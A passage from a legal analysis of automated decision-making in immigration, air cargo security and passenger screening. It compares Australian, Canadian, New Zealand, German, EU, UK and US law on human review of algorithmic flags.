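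The majority conceded that the result might look unfair but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this, given how much agencies already mixed automated and human work. *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that in October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear an appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

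The software in this case only filled in a letter and did not assess Pintarich, so the judges did not have to say what happens when an agency deliberately leaves a choice to a program. But applying the majority's test to such a system would create problems for both agencies and travellers. If a program refuses a traveller and no person has reached a conclusion, the agency may have made no decision it can rely on. The traveller may also struggle to challenge the refusal, because Australia's main judicial review statute covers "decisions". For the same reason, if the program clears a traveller, the agency could later disown the clearance.

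Kerr's approach avoids these results but binds agencies to some decisions produced by malfunctions. That drawback seems acceptable. As Kerr pointed out, the law already lets an agency treat some seriously flawed decisions as having no effect, and the tax office had chosen not to make that argument.

### Australia's deeming clause

A legislature can also pass a deeming clause, a provision that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Australia's Parliament added one to the Migration Act in 2001 as section 495A, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Migration Alliance's *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), a critical post on a blog for migration agents, quotes the section. The minister may "arrange for the use, under the Minister's control, of computer programs" to make decisions and exercise powers under listed parts of migration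 law. The minister "is taken to have" made any decision that a program makes under such an arrangement.

Under this clause, the lack of a mental process, which was the problem in Pintarich, no longer matters for visas. But many migration powers arise only when the minister is "satisfied" of something, and a court could still ask whether a minister who is deemed to have decided is also deemed to have been satisfied. The clause sets no standard of accuracy and does not exclude discretionary decisions. Its closest thing to a safeguard is the phrase "under the Minister's control", which an agency would struggle to satisfy with a self-learning system whose changes nobody approves. A companion provision, section 495B, lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision when a program was not working correctly.

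Because the clause is general, the department can bring new tools under it without returning to Parliament. In 2012 a senator asked where the authority for SkillSelect, a system that invites skilled workers to apply for visas, came from. The department answered in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012) that the power to issue invitations fell within the law that section 495A already covered.

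Policy is stricter than the statute. The department said in The Koala News' *Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system* that computers may grant visas but a human officer always makes the decision to refuse one. Section 495A is worded generally and does not require a human to make refusal decisions, so a later government could drop the practice without amending the section.

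Australia has copied the device in other legislation, with variations. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* lets the health minister arrange for programs to take administrative action but puts those programs under the control of the department's secretary. The minister therefore holds the power while the secretary supervises the machine, and a court that wanted a bad output explained would have to turn to the secretary.

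### Canada's officer who uses a system

Canada's Parliament treated the official as the decision-maker and the software as a tool. Under section 186.1(5) of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), the minister may use "an electronic system, including an automated system" to decide a matter. An officer may also use such a system to make a decision or proceed with an examination, if the minister has made it available to that officer. Under this wording the system itself makes no decisions, so no deeming clause is needed to attribute them to an official.

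The subsection opens with "For greater certainty", a phrase drafters use when they believe the law already allows something. Yet the order that brought the provisions into force, in the *Canada Gazette*, *Vol. 151, No. 21* (2017), described their purpose as setting out "clear authorities to use electronic means". Both could be true, but if the clause only confirmed an existing power, officials under other statutes have that power too, whereas if it created one, they need a clause of their own. Whether they need one is still unsettled for Canadian air cargo.

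The wording also leaves unclear what an officer must do to "use" a system. *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (McEvenue and Mann, 2021) describes a visitor visa pilot in which Canada's immigration department tested this point. Data scientists trained a model on more than 180,000 past applications decided in Beijing, and a senior officer reviewed and approved the resulting rules.

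The system then sorted new online applications from China and India by complexity. By late 2019 it had sorted more than 160,000 and found over 55,000 applicants eligible, with no further officer involvement in that finding. Officers still checked those applicants for admissibility, which includes security and criminal records, and the system never refused anyone. If any officer "used" the system to find these 55,000 people eligible, it was presumably the one who had approved the rules.

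The clause does not require notice or reasons when an officer uses a system. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automated decisions in Canadian immigration, describes courts struggling to review these decisions for procedural fairness. It recommends putting procedural protections into the immigration act itself.

### New Zealand's boarding decisions

New Zealand's law comes closest to the situation at an airport. Before a flight to New Zealand, the airline sends passengers' details to the immigration authority, whose chief executive may decide under section 97 of the *Immigration Act 2009* whether each person can board. Section 29 lets the chief executive make that decision "by means of an automated electronic system" that analyses information about the person, "using criteria predetermined by the chief executive". The system can therefore lawfully keep someone off an aircraft before any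 person has looked at the case.

For visas and entry permission, section 28 adds a deeming clause. Any grant or refusal by the system must "for all purposes be treated as a decision" by an officer with the authority to make it. Any rights a person has against an officer's decision therefore also apply to the system's.

A self-learning system could hardly satisfy the requirement that criteria be "predetermined". It is less clear whether a fixed model does, because the chief executive settles the model's weights by approving it but does not choose the criteria as someone writing a rule would.

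Parliament guaranteed a human alternative in only one of these provisions. Section 29A allows an automated system to confirm that someone is a New Zealand citizen only if a person is also available to do so. Section 29 has no such guarantee for a foreign traveller whom the system refuses to let board, although that traveller has more to lose from an automated result than a citizen who can have a person check instead.

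### Germany's two conditions

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal administrative procedure act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if two conditions are met. A legal provision must permit it ("sofern dies durch Rechtsvorschrift zugelassen ist"), and the decision must involve neither discretion over what to do (*Ermessen*) nor the margin that courts leave an authority when it applies a vague legal term to the facts (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

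Section 35a does not itself permit full automation, so legislators have to permit it subject by subject. One example is *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* ("fully automated issue of notices"), which lets public broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically. Like section 35a, it excludes discretionary decisions. A fee notice suits automation because the law fixes both the amount and who must pay. If an authority "may" search a traveller, section 35a would not let it automate that choice, however accurate its software. An authority that must refuse boarding to everyone on a list could perhaps automate the refusal if a law allowed it.

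Some German scholars consider the ban on automating discretion too broad. They argue that an authority can decide in advance how to use its discretion in ordinary cases, and that automation becomes a problem only when a case may have special features. Section 24 of the act partly addresses this concern by requiring an authority that uses automatic equipment to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automatic procedure would miss. An advantage of the ban is that officials can apply it without judging how special a case is.

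The weak point of section 35a is the word "vollständig" ("entirely"). The section no longer applies once an official takes part, and it sets no minimum for that part. Austria's general procedure law is stricter as worded. It requires a person to approve an authority's decisions, according to a note the Austrian Parliament published with a draft that would permit full automation. Germany is also revising its act. In June 2026 the federal government aimed to put a bill to cabinet by the end of the year, with rules that treat an application as approved when a deadline passes.

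### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Most screening tools only make recommendations, so an agency can say that a person decides. In *The Computer Says So*, which compares immigration tools in Britain, Canada and the United States, Schwarzmann (2024) partly accepts this description. She prefers "automated recommendation-making" to "automated decision-making", but would replace "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making" because people shape the outcome at many points.

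McEvenue and Mann, two Canadian officials, put the possible arrangements on a scale. At one end, software sorts files and shows the officer only how complex each one is. Further along, it adds a summary, then a recommendation, then a decision that an officer reviews, and finally a decision that nobody reviews. The scale is useful for designers, but it measures what the officer receives, not how the officer uses it. If officers have learned to refuse complex applications, the label "complex" alone can lead to a refusal. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), a Canadian immigration firm, therefore asks whether the automation "influences adjudicative reasoning". This test covers more systems but gives an agency little guidance on which ones count.

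Canadian courts have asked whether the tool removes the officer's discretion. McEvenue and Mann describe Dhillon v Canada (2016), in which a traveller objected to a border system that automatically sent past offenders for a second examination. The Federal Court found that the system did not fetter officers' discretion because it did not refer the traveller on every entry, and the court compared it to an institutional memory. McEvenue and Mann advise that an officer who receives a flag should still review the whole file and not treat the flag as decisive.

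Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. It covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. Article 22 remains the starting point, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting it as a list of situations in which such decisions are allowed.

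When police and similar authorities work to prevent crime or protect public security, they come under the 2016 law enforcement data directive rather than the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorizes them and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a person intervene. At an airport, the law that applies depends on who runs the tool and why, so an airline's identity check and a police search of the same passenger list can fall under different laws. The EU's rules on passenger data add a separate duty of human review.

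In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a government agency to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions just by adding an employee. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score, and it gave her only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications.

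The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA itself would owe no explanation under these rules. The ruling concerns private contracts and the GDPR, so a court would have to extend it to public security. The directive's wording is close enough to make that likely, and the same gap in protection would arise if an airline refused a passenger because of a government score the airline could not explain.

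European data protection authorities had already addressed token review by an employee in their 2018 guidelines, which said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

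Under British law, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced this test when it replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The act does not specify how long a review must last or what the reviewer must see, but ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful involvement.

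Parliament combined this stricter definition with looser limits on automated decisions. A British organization may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells the people affected, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data or biometric identification. Police have similar rules, but can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as national security if a person is meaningfully involved in reconsidering the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

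### Ten seconds per flag

A hypothetical case shows how the European and British tests differ. A tool flags 10,000 passengers in a year. One officer reviews each flag for ten seconds, accepting 9,990 and rejecting 10. Only 10 of the flagged passengers are dangerous, as in the earlier example of screening for rare threats.

If accepting a flag leads only to a brief pat-down, a 99.9% acceptance rate may be proper, because even a small chance of a weapon can justify a short search. A pat-down is also probably too minor to count as a significant effect under either test. If accepting a flag instead keeps the passenger from boarding, the officer has turned away at least 9,980 harmless people, and the review has done almost nothing to separate them from the dangerous ones.

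SCHUFA supports treating the flag itself as the decision when a passenger is refused boarding. The lender in that case almost always followed low scores, and this officer follows flags just as consistently. The agency could answer that one body both flags and decides here, so passengers don't face the gap in protection that could arise between the two organizations in SCHUFA. That would not help much, since a court could still find that a ten-second review was a token gesture and that the decision was solely automated. The agency would need a law that authorized the practice and gave passengers safeguards.

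The British test depends on what the officer could do in those ten seconds. If the screen shows a passport photograph beside a live one, ten seconds may be enough to see that they show different people. If it shows a red score without reasons, the officer has nothing to assess, and more time would not help. A risk score built by profiling also counts against the agency, so the involvement of an officer who sees only that score would probably not be meaningful.

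The tests can give different results on different facts. Suppose the officer studies each full file for twenty minutes and still accepts 99.9% of flags. That would probably meet the British test. The result under SCHUFA depends on whether the officer relied on the flag or reached the same view independently, and the acceptance rate cannot show which. The same ambiguity affects the Canadian visa pilot, where officers who checked a random tenth of cases agreed with the model 99.5% of the time. The department took this as proof of accuracy, but the agreement is good evidence only if the officers did not know the model's answer when they formed their own. An officer who glances at a bare score and rejects 40% of flags is not relying heavily on the tool, but may be guessing, which is hardly meaningful involvement.

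Older doctrines would help the passenger less. Under the majority's test in Pintarich, ten seconds of thought is still a mental process, so the officer has made a decision, even if a poor one. Germany's section 35a would probably not apply, because an official took part. An American court would start by presuming that the officer had considered the case, and the passenger would need the system's logs to argue otherwise.

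An agency could test whether its officer was making the decisions by mixing a few hundred deliberately wrong flags into the queue. If the officer rejected most of them, that would show ten seconds is enough for the task. If the officer accepted them at the usual rate, the agency could hardly claim that a person was deciding.

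## How does the law treat an algorithm that assesses air cargo?

In October 2010, terrorists hid bombs in printers and sent them from Yemen to the United States as air cargo. The bombs had already been on several flights when intelligence agencies found them. Canada and the United States responded by collecting data about cargo before carriers load it, and both now use software to identify risky shipments. Canada's programme is called Pre-load Air Cargo Targeting, or PACT. When the government wrote the rules for PACT, it knew that an algorithm would do most of the assessing, but the rules do not mention the algorithm.

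PACT began in 2012 as a voluntary pilot. It became mandatory on 1 April 2025, when a new Part 12 of the Canadian Aviation Security Regulations took effect. Part 12 covers cargo on flights into Canada, but not mail or passengers' baggage. The federal cabinet made Part 12 under its general power to regulate aviation security in section 4.71 of the Aeronautics Act.

### One crate to Toronto

Suppose a carrier plans to fly a crate of machine parts from Istanbul to Toronto. Part 12, in the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Security Regulations, 2012 (Air Cargo)* (2024), requires the carrier to send the Minister of Transport the crate's waybill number, the names and addresses of the shipper and the recipient, a description, the number of pieces and the total weight before loading it (section 741). The minister then confirms receipt. In practice a computer at Transport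 Canada, the minister's department, sends the confirmation, usually within seconds.

If the data raise a concern, the minister can ask for more information, such as a packing list, and the carrier must supply it. The minister can also ask the carrier to screen the crate (section 742). A carrier that finds a threat item must take control of the crate at once and remove the threat. Whatever the result, the carrier must report the screening method, date and time before the flight leaves.

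Under section 743, the carrier must not transport the crate until the minister has confirmed receipt of the data. If the minister asked for more information or for screening, the carrier must also wait until the minister confirms that no further action will follow. If the minister issues a "Do Not Load" notice, the carrier must not transport the crate. Breaking section 743 can bring a penalty of up to C$25,000.

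No cargo may fly without a confirmation, so a computer failure at Transport Canada could ground all of it. When the Canada Gazette (2023) published the draft rules, the department's fallback was for officials to assess shipments in Microsoft Excel, concentrating on high-risk regions.

### Where the algorithm appears

Part 12 gives each of these steps to "the Minister" and never mentions an algorithm, a score or a computer. It comes closest in section 741(3), which requires carriers to supply more information "so that the aviation security risk may be assessed" but does not specify who assesses the risk or how. All the duties in Part 12 fall on carriers. No section requires the Minister to assess the data, or sets a standard of accuracy or a test for issuing a Do Not Load notice.

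Transport Canada describes the algorithm in the regulatory impact analysis statement, an explanation that the Canada Gazette printed after the regulations with a note that it "is not part of the Regulations". According to the statement, the algorithm will assess the cargo data and notify an official if it detects something of concern. The official will then choose whether to request information, request screening or issue a notice. The department promises that a "human operator" will make all such decisions. Canadian courts consult these statements when they interpret a regulation, but a statement cannot add a duty that the regulation lacks.

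Transport Canada probably has legal authority to use the algorithm anyway. As long as an official makes each request, the software is a tool, and the official acts for the minister in the usual way. The drafting also helps with clearances, because ordinary cargo needs only a confirmation of receipt, which takes no judgement. Nobody has to decide that the cargo is safe, because it flies unless someone objects. The department therefore has no decision to attribute to a computer, and no obvious need for a deeming clause or a provision like the one in Canada's immigration act.

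That reasoning no longer applies once a carrier has answered a request, because the minister must then confirm that no further action will follow, which takes judgement. If Transport Canada let the software send that confirmation or issue a Do Not Load notice, a carrier or shipper could fairly object that the regulations gave the power to the minister and that nothing in them lets a computer use it.

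### Taking off before the assessment is finished

A confirmation of receipt means only that the data arrived. Transport Canada sends a separate "assessment complete" message when the algorithm has finished, but carriers do not have to wait for it. Three trade associations and one company asked for this message during the consultation, but none wanted it to be mandatory before loading, and some firmly opposed that. Transport Canada had already dropped a plan for a fixed deadline for sending data because express couriers could not meet it. A carrier can therefore send its data just before loading, receive the confirmation and lawfully take off while the assessment is still running.

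If the algorithm then flags the crate, the department can at least find it, because section 744 requires carriers to report each flight's number, departure time and waybill numbers before the aircraft reaches Canada. But Part 12 contains no power to divert an aircraft, so the minister would have to use the emergency powers in the Aeronautics Act. Making carriers wait for the second message would close this gap but cause some delay.

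Waiting would not stop a bomb that the algorithm rates as low risk. No official would receive a notification, the carrier would get both messages, and the crate would fly. Part 12 provides no second check after this automatic clearance. It requires screening on flights into Canada only when the minister asks for it, whereas carriers on flights leaving Canada must screen all cargo that has not come through a secure supply chain. The crate would still undergo whatever screening Turkey requires at Istanbul. Transport Canada presents PACT as a supplement to that kind of screening, so a miss leaves the crate about as well guarded as it was before the programme existed, provided that nobody at the departure airport has become less careful because Canada is also checking.

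### What the pilot's numbers measure

The pilot assessed more than 2.74 million shipments. Transport Canada asked for more information 921 times (about once in 2,975 shipments) and for screening eight times (about once in 342,000). It never issued a Do Not Load notice.

These numbers mostly reflect assessments by human analysts. During the pilot, carriers emailed their data and an analyst assessed each shipment by hand. The carriers were volunteers, and at the start they accounted for only 10% to 15% of the cargo bound for Canada. Transport Canada automated the work because analysts could not do this for every carrier. According to OECD OPSI (2018), an observatory of public-sector innovation, the department reasoned that even at an unrealistically fast one message a minute, an employee would get through less than 10% of a year's messages. The department then used the pilot's rates to forecast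 how many requests the new system would produce, which assumes that software will raise concerns about as often as the analysts did.

In an early trial of the software, described on another OECD OPSI page, developers used machine learning to relate the contents of cargo messages to whether those messages had warranted a higher risk rating. A model built this way learns what past assessors found suspicious. It is unlikely to learn what a bomb shipment looks like, because the pilot's published results do not include one. Transport Canada's later proof of concept also applied risk assessment rules. The department describes the working system only as "advanced analytics, powered by AI", so it may use rules, a trained model or both.

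The department concedes that it does not know how much PACT reduces the risk of an attack. It estimates that the loss of life in an attack on the scale of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people, would alone cost about C$2.47 billion, and that the programme costs C$5.4 million over ten years. On these figures, PACT would pay for itself if it cut the chance of one such attack during the decade by about 0.2 percentage points. The C$5.4 million leaves out foreign carriers and money already spent on the computer system. The comparison is still a good argument for checking cargo data, but it provides no evidence that the algorithm finds bombs.

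The forecasts for human review are more encouraging. The 2023 draft predicted that officials would send Canadian carriers about 49,000 requests for information and 289 requests for screening a year, but its analysts had in effect counted every kilogram of cargo as a shipment. The corrected forecast is 147 requests for information and one or two for screening a year. The pilot rated about 1% of shipments as something other than low risk. For Canadian carriers, that would mean roughly 11 flagged shipments a day at first, and foreign carriers would add more. Transport Canada planned to have four analysts do this work, and they should have time to read each file properly before acting on it.

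### The Treasury Board directive

Transport Canada has committed to following the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a policy that applies across the federal government. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments. The directive covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers".

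This definition is much wider than the European rules on "solely" automated decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision, and covers a score, summary or recommendation that the officer sees while making it. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by calling a system decision support. The main exclusion is for software that only applies clear criteria already set by law, such as a minimum age.

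The directive's requirements depend on a system's impact level. The department determines this level itself by answering 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

| Impact level | Share of risk points | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | Software or a person | No special approval |
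| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software or a person | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text, which the Treasury Board amended on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still states that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. Before the amendments, the secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that departments send the secretariat a signed summary of their compliance before launching a system. The current assessment tool cites a reporting duty with the same number as that proposal,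 so the board probably adopted some version of it.

A weakness of the scoring is that a department can use other safeguards to avoid the most direct one, a final decision by a person. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as consultation and audit trails, may take 15% off its risk score. In an invented example, a system with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where no person is needed. A department that does not know the answer to a question is also told to choose the option with the lowest score, which can lower the system's level.

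Transport Canada has published its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2024) of PACT. The open data entry does not give the impact level, but another catalogue lists the department's *Peer Review Assessment Report Summary* (2026) for the same programme. The directive's 2023 text requires peer review only from Level II upwards, so PACT is probably at Level II or higher. At Level III, the directive would forbid the department to let software alone issue a Do Not Load notice. It would not forbid this at Level II, where the promise of a human operator would rest on the impact statement.

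The directive also requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch. This testing matters more for PACT than Transport Canada's impact statement suggests, because the cargo data include names and addresses, which can reveal a great deal about race, ethnicity and religion. The department expected no difference in effect by any of the three because the data do not record them. Transport Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for the Pre-load Air Cargo Targeting Program* accepts that the data may relate to a specific individual.

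### What the directive cannot do

The directive is an internal policy, so it cannot authorize a computer to exercise a power that the regulations give to the minister. It also doesn't give a shipper a right to compensation if a department ignores it. The Treasury Board chooses the consequences under its management powers in the Financial Administration Act.

An internal review board can also grant departments exceptions to particular requirements of the directive. National security systems fall outside the directive, although the guide urges departments to follow as much of it as they can without harming security. If Transport Canada classed PACT as a national security system, following the directive would become voluntary.

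The Treasury Board has amended the directive three times since 2019 without a vote in Parliament. It can respond to new technology in months, and its definition of an automated system is broader than most legislatures' definitions. But if a government found human review too slow, it could remove the requirement just as quickly. A statute could require a person to make every decision to stop a shipment, set a standard for detection and give shippers a right to reasons, and the government could not drop these requirements without Parliament's approval. A regulation could do much of the same, but cabinet could later repeal it.

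A shipper would have some remedy today. If software stopped a shipment by itself, a court might hold the department to its promise of a human operator and send the matter back for a person to decide. That promise would be much harder to use against a clearance, because the department never said a person would look at cargo the algorithm rated low risk.

### The American programme

The United States began its own pilot in December 2010 and made the program mandatory in June 2018. Under Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS), carriers send data to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) before loading. CBP and TSA staff run the data through CBP's Automated Targeting System and can request information, request screening or forbid loading. CBP's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025) cites section 343(a) of the Trade Act of 2002 as the legal basis, which lets CBP require electronic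 cargo data before goods arrive. As in Canada, the law explicitly authorizes the agency to collect the data, and the agency chooses how to analyse them.

The 2018 rule required six pieces of information for every shipment. In July 2024, incendiary devices started fires at several cargo facilities in Europe, and in November 2025 CBP raised the number to ten, including the recipient's email address and telephone number. Carriers may also have to report much more about shippers who are not verified "known consignors", including when the shipper opened an account, how often it ships, how it pays and the IP address of the device that created the account. Much of this information concerns the sender's behaviour, so the programme now assesses senders almost as much as their shipments.

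Citing the fires and classified intelligence, CBP put the new rule into effect on the day it was published and invited comments afterwards. Canada first gave the public 75 days to comment on its draft. Carriers could not learn from either country's published rules how much weight the software gives each item.

Better figures exist for the American system than for the Canadian one. GAO's *Air Cargo Security* (2021) analysed a random 2% of the shipments sent to the United States in 2019, a sample of about 3.3 million. It estimated that the targeting system sent 0.42% of shipments to analysts and that CBP placed a hold on 0.001%. Over the whole year, that is about 690,000 reviews and 1,600 holds, or one hold for every 420 shipments reviewed. Nearly two-thirds of the reviewed shipments had not been flagged by an active targeting rule or other risk tool. Some were in the queue because the carrier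 had left out information, and they stayed there after the carrier supplied it, until an analyst cleared them. As of 2021, CBP had never issued a "do not load" order, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*.

More than 99.5% of shipments therefore went ahead without a manual review. The system's effectiveness depends on its rules, which CBP panels review before they expire. Officials told GAO that they consider how often a rule leads to a referral and the results of those referrals, but did not believe a systematic statistical analysis was possible because each rule's circumstances are unique. Real bombs are too rare for CBP to measure a detection rate from them, but it could enter invented dangerous shipments into the system and count how many are flagged.

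A flag is useful only if the cargo is held until someone resolves it. GAO also describes a DHS inspector general audit of 309 referrals of high-risk shipments from fiscal years 2017 and 2018. In 138 of them (45%), the carrier had not fully resolved the referral before the cargo left for the United States. Participation was voluntary for most of that period, so the figure probably overstates the problem under the mandatory rule. However, the inspector general blamed weak procedures at CBP and TSA, which a legal ban on departure does not fix.

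### Why a data check does not count as screening

TSA can use the targeting system to select crates for extra screening, but federal law does not let it exempt a crate on a passenger aircraft from ordinary screening because the system rated it low risk. Section 44901(g) of title 49 requires the screening of all cargo on passenger aircraft, and paragraph (4) lists methods such as X-rays, explosives detection machines, dogs and physical searches. TSA may approve additional methods, but these cannot consist only of reviewing information about the cargo's contents or verifying the shipper's identity.

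If the algorithm misses a bomb on a passenger flight to the United States, a machine, a dog or a searcher should therefore still examine the cargo. Canada's Part 12 has no such requirement, although about half of all air cargo there travels on passenger flights. The American provision does not depend on a definition of an algorithm, so it applies equally to a clerk with a list and to the most capable AI model. However, it does not cover aircraft that carry only cargo, and TSA lets carriers follow another country's security programme if it judges that programme to be as good as its own.

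The physical check may also rely on software. From January 2020 to April 2021, TSA tried out a computed tomography scanner on parcels at a UPS hub in Louisville, Kentucky. The scanner builds a three-dimensional image and searches it for explosives. TSA could not use live explosives at the hub, so it relied on the manufacturer's test kit, which showed a green, yellow or red light. The kit performed only two of the eight image tests in the national standard. GAO found that TSA had not validated that a green light meant the scanner still detected explosives as well as it had in the laboratory. TSA officials believed the government's laboratory certified such kits, but the laboratory told GAO it did not. GAO recommended that TSA collect the missing data before approving scanners for carriers to use, and DHS agreed.

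## What must happen after an algorithm picks out a passenger?

Canada promises that a person will decide before anyone stops a crate, but only in a statement printed after the regulations. The European Union put a similar safeguard for air passengers into legislation with its 2016 PNR Directive. Authorities may run every passenger's booking data through software, but a person must review each match before the police receive it. Canada leaves that review to agency procedure, and the United States has relied more on checking the rules that select people.

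### How the PNR Directive works

Each member state has a passenger information unit, which must belong to an authority that fights terrorism and serious crime. Germany's is in the Federal Criminal Police Office. Before a flight, the airline sends the unit the booking data it holds under 19 headings, including names, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. This duty covers flights between the EU and other countries, and a state may extend it to flights within the EU.

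The unit's software then checks the data against databases, such as lists of wanted people, and against "pre-determined criteria", the directive's term for risk rules. Under Article 6(5), a member of staff must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means". The unit may pass the match to the police, customs or another competent authority only after this review, and that authority decides whether to act.

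Article 7(6) of the PNR Directive forbids the competent authority to make a decision based only on automated processing if it has an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affects them. Unlike the EU's general rules for police, Article 7(6) makes no exception for decisions that a law authorizes, so a member state cannot let police act against a passenger on an unreviewed PNR match. After SCHUFA, review by an officer who almost always follows the match may not satisfy the rule either.

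These checks apply only to passengers whom the software picks out. Nobody has to review the others.

### Five wrong matches in six

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organization, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive was valid. In June 2022 the CJEU upheld it, but only by reading several provisions narrowly. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that respect for fundamental rights requires states to limit their powers under the directive to what is strictly necessary.

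According to the CJEU, human review in 2018 and 2019 showed that the software had wrongly matched at least five of every six people it identified. The figure comes from a working document that the European Commission (2020) attached to its review of the directive's first two years.

The figure measures how often reviewers rejected a match. It does not show how many dangerous passengers the software missed. The Court mentioned that the software could miss some but gave no number. Review also did not prove that the passengers in the remaining sixth of matches had committed a crime, since a reviewer only confirms that the authorities should look further.

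Five wrong matches for every correct one is far better than the 1,000 to one in the earlier hypothetical example. Much of the difference probably comes from the databases. Staff can often confirm whether a passenger is the person on a wanted list by checking a date of birth or passport number, and wanted people are more common than terrorists.

The Court accepted that these errors limited the system's usefulness, but held that it could still contribute to fighting terrorism and serious crime because it had already identified passengers who posed a risk. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on human verification working properly. This review is therefore part of what makes the directive lawful, and a state that let it become a formality would weaken its case for processing everyone's data. The Court also took the errors into account when it assessed how far the system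 intrudes on privacy, because each wrong match leads an official to study an innocent person's travel.

### Which databases and criteria a unit may use

The directive lets a unit compare passengers' data with "relevant databases", including those on people or objects sought or under alert. Lawyers normally read "including" to mean that other databases also qualify. The Court feared that units would search intelligence files or even privately run databases, and build detailed profiles of people solely because they planned to fly. It therefore held that units may use only databases on people or objects sought or under alert.

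The CJEU also required objective and non-discriminatory grounds for entering a person in such a database. This extends legal control to the earlier decision to list someone, which is where officials make the real judgement about that person, as with the American watchlist. Units may use the databases only to fight terrorism and serious crime that has an objective link to air travel. The link can be indirect, for example if a suspect flies somewhere to prepare a crime or avoid prosecution.

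The Court explained in detail what the directive means by requiring the criteria in risk rules to be targeted, proportionate and specific. A rule must target people whom the authorities might reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. It can use conduct in booking and taking a flight that experience has linked to such crimes, but it must also take account of circumstances that point towards innocence. The unit must set its criteria in advance, which rules out self-learning systems, and review them regularly, using what it has learned to reduce false positives.

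The directive bars units from basing criteria on a passenger's ethnicity or race, religious or other convictions, politics, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU held that this ban also covers indirect discrimination, where a neutrally worded rule puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

In a hypothetical example, a unit wants to find drug couriers. It cannot select passengers who order halal meals, because that rule depends on religion. It could consider a rule that selects people who pay cash for a one-way ticket the day before departure on a certain route. But if most passengers on the route belong to one ethnic minority and often book late to visit relatives, the rule may still burden that minority unfairly. The unit might then exclude families travelling together from the rule, if couriers rarely travel that way.

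Testing for this kind of discrimination is hard because the directive forbids processing PNR data that reveal ethnic origin or religion, so a unit cannot count how many members of a minority its rule selects. It would have to use other evidence, such as complaints or general statistics about who flies the route. The list of forbidden characteristics omits age, sex and nationality, but a rule that used them would still have to be targeted and proportionate.

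### What the reviewer must check and record

A reviewer first has to decide whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The unit must not pass the match on if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if the unit has reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result.

Member states must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, so that staff treat similar cases alike. Units must document all the processing, including the human review, so that someone can later check whether it was lawful. The Court did not explicitly require reviewers to write down reasons for each match. But if a log recorded only "accepted" or "rejected", an auditor could not check whether the reviewer had grounds for suspicion. When an authority receives a match, it must consider the reviewer's conclusion and prefer it to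 the software's result if they differ.

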